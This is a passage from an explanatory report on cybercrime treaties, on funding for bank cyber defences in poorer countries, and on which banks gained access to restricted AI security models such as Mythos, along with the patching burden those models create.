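When the attackers, the computers they used and the stolen money are in different countries, investigators need help from each country. Three treaties cover this kind of help. Signing a treaty usually shows only that a state intends to join, and the state is bound once it ratifies or accedes.

| Treaty | In force? | How many states |
|---|---|---|
| African Union's Malabo Convention (2014) | Since June 2023 | 15 of the union's 55 members had ratified when it took effect |
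| Council of Europe's Budapest Convention (2001) | Since July 2004 | About 80 parties in late 2025 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Probably not yet; needs 40 ratifications | More than 60 signed when it opened in October 2025 |

The UN's convention against organised crime also needed 40 ratifications and took almost three years to come into force after it opened for signature. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would take effect in 2028.

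The **Malabo Convention** requires its members to pass laws against computer crime, protect personal data and set up national cybersecurity bodies. Ghana, Senegal and Zambia were among the first 15 countries to ratify it, but Nigeria and Kenya were not. For cross-border cases, the convention mostly encourages members to sign assistance agreements with each other, so an investigator in Accra who needs records from Lusaka may still have to request them through some other arrangement.

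The Budapest Convention gives police a practical way to preserve evidence held abroad. Countries outside Europe can join, and Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, Sri Lanka and the Philippines have done so. Each member must have a contact point that answers at any hour. A member can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for the data. This matters because companies often delete login records after a few weeks, and a formal request can take months. If an attacker used a commercial AI model, the same procedure could preserve the AI company's record of the attacker's prompts. This wouldn't help if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

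The Budapest procedures preserve data but do not freeze bank accounts. The UN convention has its own round-the-clock network and goes further, requiring members to be able to act on each other's confiscation orders and to consider returning the proceeds to victims. Bangladesh and the Philippines already have similar duties under the UN's older convention against organised crime, to which both belong. A new treaty also can't make a court work quickly or settle whether RCBC owes the money.

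### The dispute over the UN convention

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups oppose the UN convention mainly because it covers much more than hacking. Members can ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments punish same-sex relationships or criticism of officials that severely, and could use the convention to get a critic's messages from abroad. The groups also object that the convention requires strong surveillance powers but leaves most safeguards to national law. Security researchers worry that the convention's broad definition of illegal access could expose them to prosecution for honest work. Losing their help would especially hurt countries with few specialists, whose banks may depend on outsiders to tell them about flaws.

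The convention's defenders reply that it forbids any reading that would allow the suppression of human rights. A state can refuse a request if it has good reason to believe its purpose is to punish somebody for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. The defenders also argue that many poorer countries have stayed outside the Budapest Convention, which European states drafted largely without them, and need a way to get evidence.

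The right to refuse protects people when the government receiving the request cares about free speech, but it does little for an exile whom both governments want to silence. The critics are right about this weakness, and investigating bank theft does not require such a broad treaty. A treaty limited to computer crimes, fraud and money laundering would give investigators nearly everything they need. A country that can join the Budapest Convention should probably do that first. If it also joins the UN convention, it could pass a law that bars its officials from helping with prosecutions for speech.

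### Attackers beyond reach

All these methods need a government willing to arrest the suspect or hand over the evidence. US prosecutors have charged three North Koreans over the bank thefts, but none is known to have appeared in court. Joining a treaty would not force North Korea to give them up. Even the Budapest Convention lets a member refuse a request it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security.

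The people who handle the money are easier for the police to reach. Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American, organised teams to launder the proceeds of cash machine thefts, including one from an Indian bank. The US Department of Justice described his case when it announced the wider North Korean indictment in 2021, and a US court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison. The police could also reach the branch manager in Manila and the 11 people whom an Indian court convicted over the Cosmos Bank theft.

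Thieves need helpers to collect the money, so arresting those helpers can hurt even attackers whom no police force can arrest. The harder a helper is to replace, the more the arrest hurts. Thieves can quickly hire someone else to withdraw cash from a machine, but they may need months to find someone who can get millions of dollars through a bank without questions. Police with few investigators should therefore concentrate on the organisers and on bank employees who help them. Arresting helpers won't work against attackers who only want to disrupt a bank, and it works less well against cryptocurrency thefts, which need fewer local helpers.

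## Who pays for better defences, and who gets the AI tools?

Police and courts have recovered little of the money stolen from banks, so spending on defences before an attack usually does more good. Banks and, through fees, their customers pay for most of this. Central banks pay for some shared defences, as Ghana's did for its monitoring centre, and foreign donors help. AI has raised the cost even for the richest banks. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026).

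### Money and advice from abroad

The IMF mainly gives advice. It has averaged 27 cyber missions a year to emerging and developing economies, spread over dozens of countries. A mission can help a central bank write rules, train examiners or plan a crisis exercise, but it doesn't pay for staff to install patches at a rural bank. Adrian and colleagues want more of this help to go to supervisors' skills, threat information, and data on which suppliers and foreign systems a country depends on.

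The World Bank set up a trust fund for cybersecurity in 2021, with Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as the first donors. The fund mostly supports national work, such as assessing a country's defences and training officials. Commercial banks therefore benefit indirectly, for example when the national CERT gets better at answering their calls.

Aid from individual governments has become less dependable. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain plans to cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. These are general aid cuts and don't show what happened to cyber projects. But a monitoring centre has to pay for salaries and software licences every year, so a central bank would take a risk by relying on a foreign grant to run one. Donors are better suited to covering one-off costs, such as separating a bank's payment computers from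 its office network.

It is hard to tell how much safer this help has made banks. A count of missions measures effort, and the IMF's survey scores come from the authorities themselves. A donor could learn more by helping half of a group of similar banks first and the rest a year later. It could then compare how quickly each half installs patches and restores its records from a backup.

The advice may also fit badly. Sambuli and Grossman (2022), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, complained that recommendations tend to go only from rich countries to poorer ones. A plan that AFI (2026) published in July would let African regulators exchange warnings and learn from each other in several languages, and would be introduced in stages. The network is also planning a cybersecurity centre for the continent. An examiner who worked through Ghana's outages probably has more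 useful advice for a colleague in Zambia than a visitor from Washington, but neither can pay for the repairs.

Poorer countries have little say in international standards. The Financial Stability Board's 2026 programme included reviews of national cyber resilience frameworks and an update of its principles on the subject, according to Adrian and colleagues. The Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, already had principles for keeping services running through a disruption. The IMF note calls them an important foundation but argues that supervisors must adapt further to faster attacks that hit many banks at once. South Africa is the only African member of either body. India and Indonesia belong to both, while Ghana, Kenya and Bangladesh belong to neither. The Board consults some non-members through regional groups, where they can comment on its work but not decide it.

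### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, of which JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to groups that maintain open-source software.

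A bank in Accra can benefit from the model without having access to it. If Microsoft uses the model to repair Windows, every bank that runs Windows can install the patch. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But they mostly checked their own software and open-source products. Probably nobody checked an application that a small vendor wrote for a handful of African banks.

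In June Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to share out limited places, but it favours large countries and global suppliers. Ghana has about 35 million people, so even an attack that stopped every bank there would affect far fewer than 100 million.

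### Which banks got the models?

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries in the June expansion. The list includes India, Japan and South Korea but no African country. It is incomplete, since Anthropic said there were more than 15 countries.

Fewer than ten Indian organisations had access to Mythos in early June, some of them in banking and finance, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). India's major IT services companies were not among them. This may have mattered outside India too, because companies such as Infosys supply core banking systems to banks in Africa.

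Reports conflict about British banks' access to Anthropic's Mythos. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to give it to them within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* says they had it by the end of the month. But FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that they still could not use it. Bailey was well placed to know, so the plan was probably delayed. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave nine major British banks its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Japan's three largest banks got the same model, according to FStech's *OpenAI gives Japanese banks access to most powerful cyber model*.

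TechCentral reported that South Africa's Capitec sought early access to Mythos, but it is unclear whether the bank got it. Companies don't always announce which security tools they use, so an African bank could have access without the public knowing.

Even with an invitation, it would have been hard to run tests on data held in India, because Anthropic ran Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States, according to a source quoted by Asia Insurance Post. India's central bank planned to require any analysis of Indian customers' data to follow its rules on keeping such data in the country (NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos*). The government wanted Anthropic to host its models in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. India is a large enough market to ask for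 that, but Ghana or Nepal would probably have to accept the terms on offer or test only program code, not customers' data.

### The terms since October 2026

In October Anthropic moved from choosing partners to taking applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include its Mythos models.

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
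|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, studying malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as those for transfers between banks | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | None |

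Under these terms, a bank in Accra or Dhaka can apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic considers enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. The bank has to prove its identity, describe its security work and require two-factor authentication at login. From 15 December 2026, the second factor must be one that a fake login page can't capture. A bank that can't meet this requirement should probably secure its logins before it buys an AI tool.

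A bank with no security team could use a managed service instead. Staff at an approved company run the model on the bank's systems and send the bank a report, without giving it access to the model. Anthropic has to approve each service and aims to do so in about a week. A non-profit such as the Africa Cybersecurity Resource Centre could apply to offer this service to many small lenders, and a donor could pay for it.

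Meeting the security requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to share them. These are reasonable concerns, but they depend partly on the applicant's country, which a bank can't change. Without figures on approvals by country, nobody outside the company can tell how often Anthropic excludes banks in Africa and Asia for these reasons.

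Banks that buy through a local reseller may also be unable to join Anthropic's security programme. In October Cassava Technologies, an African technology group, became a reseller of Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Anthropic so far offers the programme on Bedrock only to customers it has exempted from having their data stored for misuse checks. A bank that buys there can still use the ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort alerts, which may be enough for many small banks.

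OpenAI also keeps its most advanced security model for verified defenders, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around*.

### Access can end overnight

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the flaws it exposed were minor.

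The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also received a request to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners' access with the government (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*). The order didn't cover older models, so the Indian organisations presumably kept Mythos Preview throughout.

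Losing such a model for two and a half weeks delays a bank that uses it to look for flaws, but could leave 900 institutions unwatched at night if the model were sorting their alerts. A central bank that relies on one foreign model therefore needs a backup, even if it is a weaker open-weight model run on its own computers. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) also advises authorities against favouring a small set of approved AI providers, because one failure could then affect many institutions at once.

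### Should more banks have access?

One argument for wide access is that organisations share software, so a bank that finds and reports a flaw in a common product protects everyone else who uses it. A weak bank also endangers the banks and payment companies connected to it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

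Opponents of wider access point out that a model that can find a flaw can usually also write the code to exploit it. Every new user adds a login that somebody could steal, and a thief would have the best chance of stealing one from a bank with few security staff. In June Anthropic admitted that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. According to TechCentral, Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, thought it right to limit access for now, even though everyone wanted it.

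Restricting access to a new AI model helps defenders only until attackers get one as good. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and nobody can withdraw them once they have been downloaded. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimates that an attack with a cheaper model such as Grok or DeepSeek can cost as little as 50 to 100 dollars. Restriction therefore makes sense for the first few months after a new model appears, when it gives defenders a head start. A bank that waits a year for approval misses it, because by then attackers have had similar tools for months.

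This is a good reason to include some organisations from poorer countries in the first group, and software vendors would be a better choice than banks. If one vendor supplies 20 small banks, approving that vendor can lead to repairs at all of them, with one login to protect instead of 20. Adrian and colleagues similarly advise these countries to concentrate scarce computing power on the specialised applications behind their payment systems, where fixes take longest.

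Large banks can also share what they find without sharing the model. Those with early access were doing this with smaller banks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026). This helps with products that many banks use, but a large American bank has no reason to examine software that only banks in Nepal use.

Few of the AI companies' subsidies go directly to banks in poorer countries or their suppliers. In August Anthropic set up a 35 million dollar fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). This helps banks everywhere indirectly. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes another fund, for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. A similar sum for the vendors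 and payment switches of poorer countries would be small compared with the 100 million dollars in credits for Glasswing.

### When repairs cause outages

A flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it, and rich banks have found repairs difficult. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week of November 2026. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner's team blamed botched patches. It also cites a newspaper report that bank chief executives had told Congress the same. This evidence is second-hand but fairly believable, since the executives were reportedly admitting their own banks' mistake.

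Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on software flaws and hired another 1,000 contractors to patch those that Mythos had exposed. Those 4,000 people, divided evenly among Ghana's 23 commercial banks, would give each bank about 174. JPMorgan had been using Mythos since April but still had an outage after seven months of early access.

Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the outages "a failure of implementation". He told Forlini that an AI model finds a flaw in seconds, but the person who approves the patch may not see which other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, thinks companies have to get through this phase and hopes the number of new flaws will peak and then fall. He compares the phase to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair, but an outage at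 one bank does more harm in a country with only five, because customers have fewer alternatives.

Waiting is dangerous too. Moody's *Arms Race* (2026) found that attackers took 44 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2025, while the median time for banks to fix one was 69 days. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other is a median. Banks in countries with thin capacity probably take longer than 69 days, and attackers have become faster since then.

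Access to a strong AI model can lengthen the patch queue at a bank that is already behind. In an invented example, a bank has 60 patches waiting. Its staff can test and install 20 a month, and 15 new ones arrive, so they would clear the queue in a year. If an AI model then finds 100 more flaws and their fixes join the queue, clearing it would take 32 months. In the meantime, the bank also holds a list of its own unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

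Now suppose the model also works out that an outsider could reach only 10 of those 160 flaws. The staff can repair those 10 in two weeks, which makes the bank much safer even though the queue is nearly as long as before. So for a bank that can't keep up with repairs, access helps if the model prioritises them or speeds them up, but does little good if it only finds more flaws. Anthropic accepts that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the bottleneck, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches. But a bank usually can't change its vendor's code, which is another reason to give vendors access first.

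Running the model costs less than checking the flaws it reports. Once the free credits were used up, Anthropic charged 25 dollars for every million tokens Mythos Preview read and 125 dollars for every million it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. An application of 2 million lines might contain about 20 million tokens. If the model read all of it ten times and wrote 5 million tokens of notes, the bill would be 5,625 dollars. If it reported 200 possible flaws and an engineer needed half a day to check each one, the checking would take 100 working days.

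### Cheaper measures

The IMF considers breaches inevitable, so it wants banks to limit how far an intruder can spread and to recover quickly (Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026)). Separating systems, limiting access and rehearsing recovery all help, and banks can do them without an AI company's permission.

Separating systems is the most expensive of these defences, because a bank needs equipment and somebody who understands the whole network. The bank can start by separating the computers that send payments. Separation may delay an AI agent by only hours, which helps if somebody is monitoring the network.

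Limiting access is mostly administrative work. A bank lists who can log in to each system, closes the accounts of people who have left, and ensures nobody can both change a payee and approve the payment. Reviewing 300 employees at ten minutes each takes one person about six working days. Tighter access would have hindered OPERA1ER, which relied on stolen passwords, and perhaps whoever changed the payees in Uganda's finance ministry.

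Rehearsing recovery also takes little staff time. If three people spend a day every three months restoring records from a backup, that takes 12 working days a year. Adding one yearly access review brings the total to 18 days, less than a fifth of the time needed to check the 200 findings in the example above.

Most small banks should probably rehearse recovery first, because it helps against ransomware, failed updates and broken servers. It can also speed up patching, because staff who know they can undo a bad patch within an hour have less reason to delay installing it. Recovery can't bring back dollars that have left the country, so banks still need limits on payments abroad.
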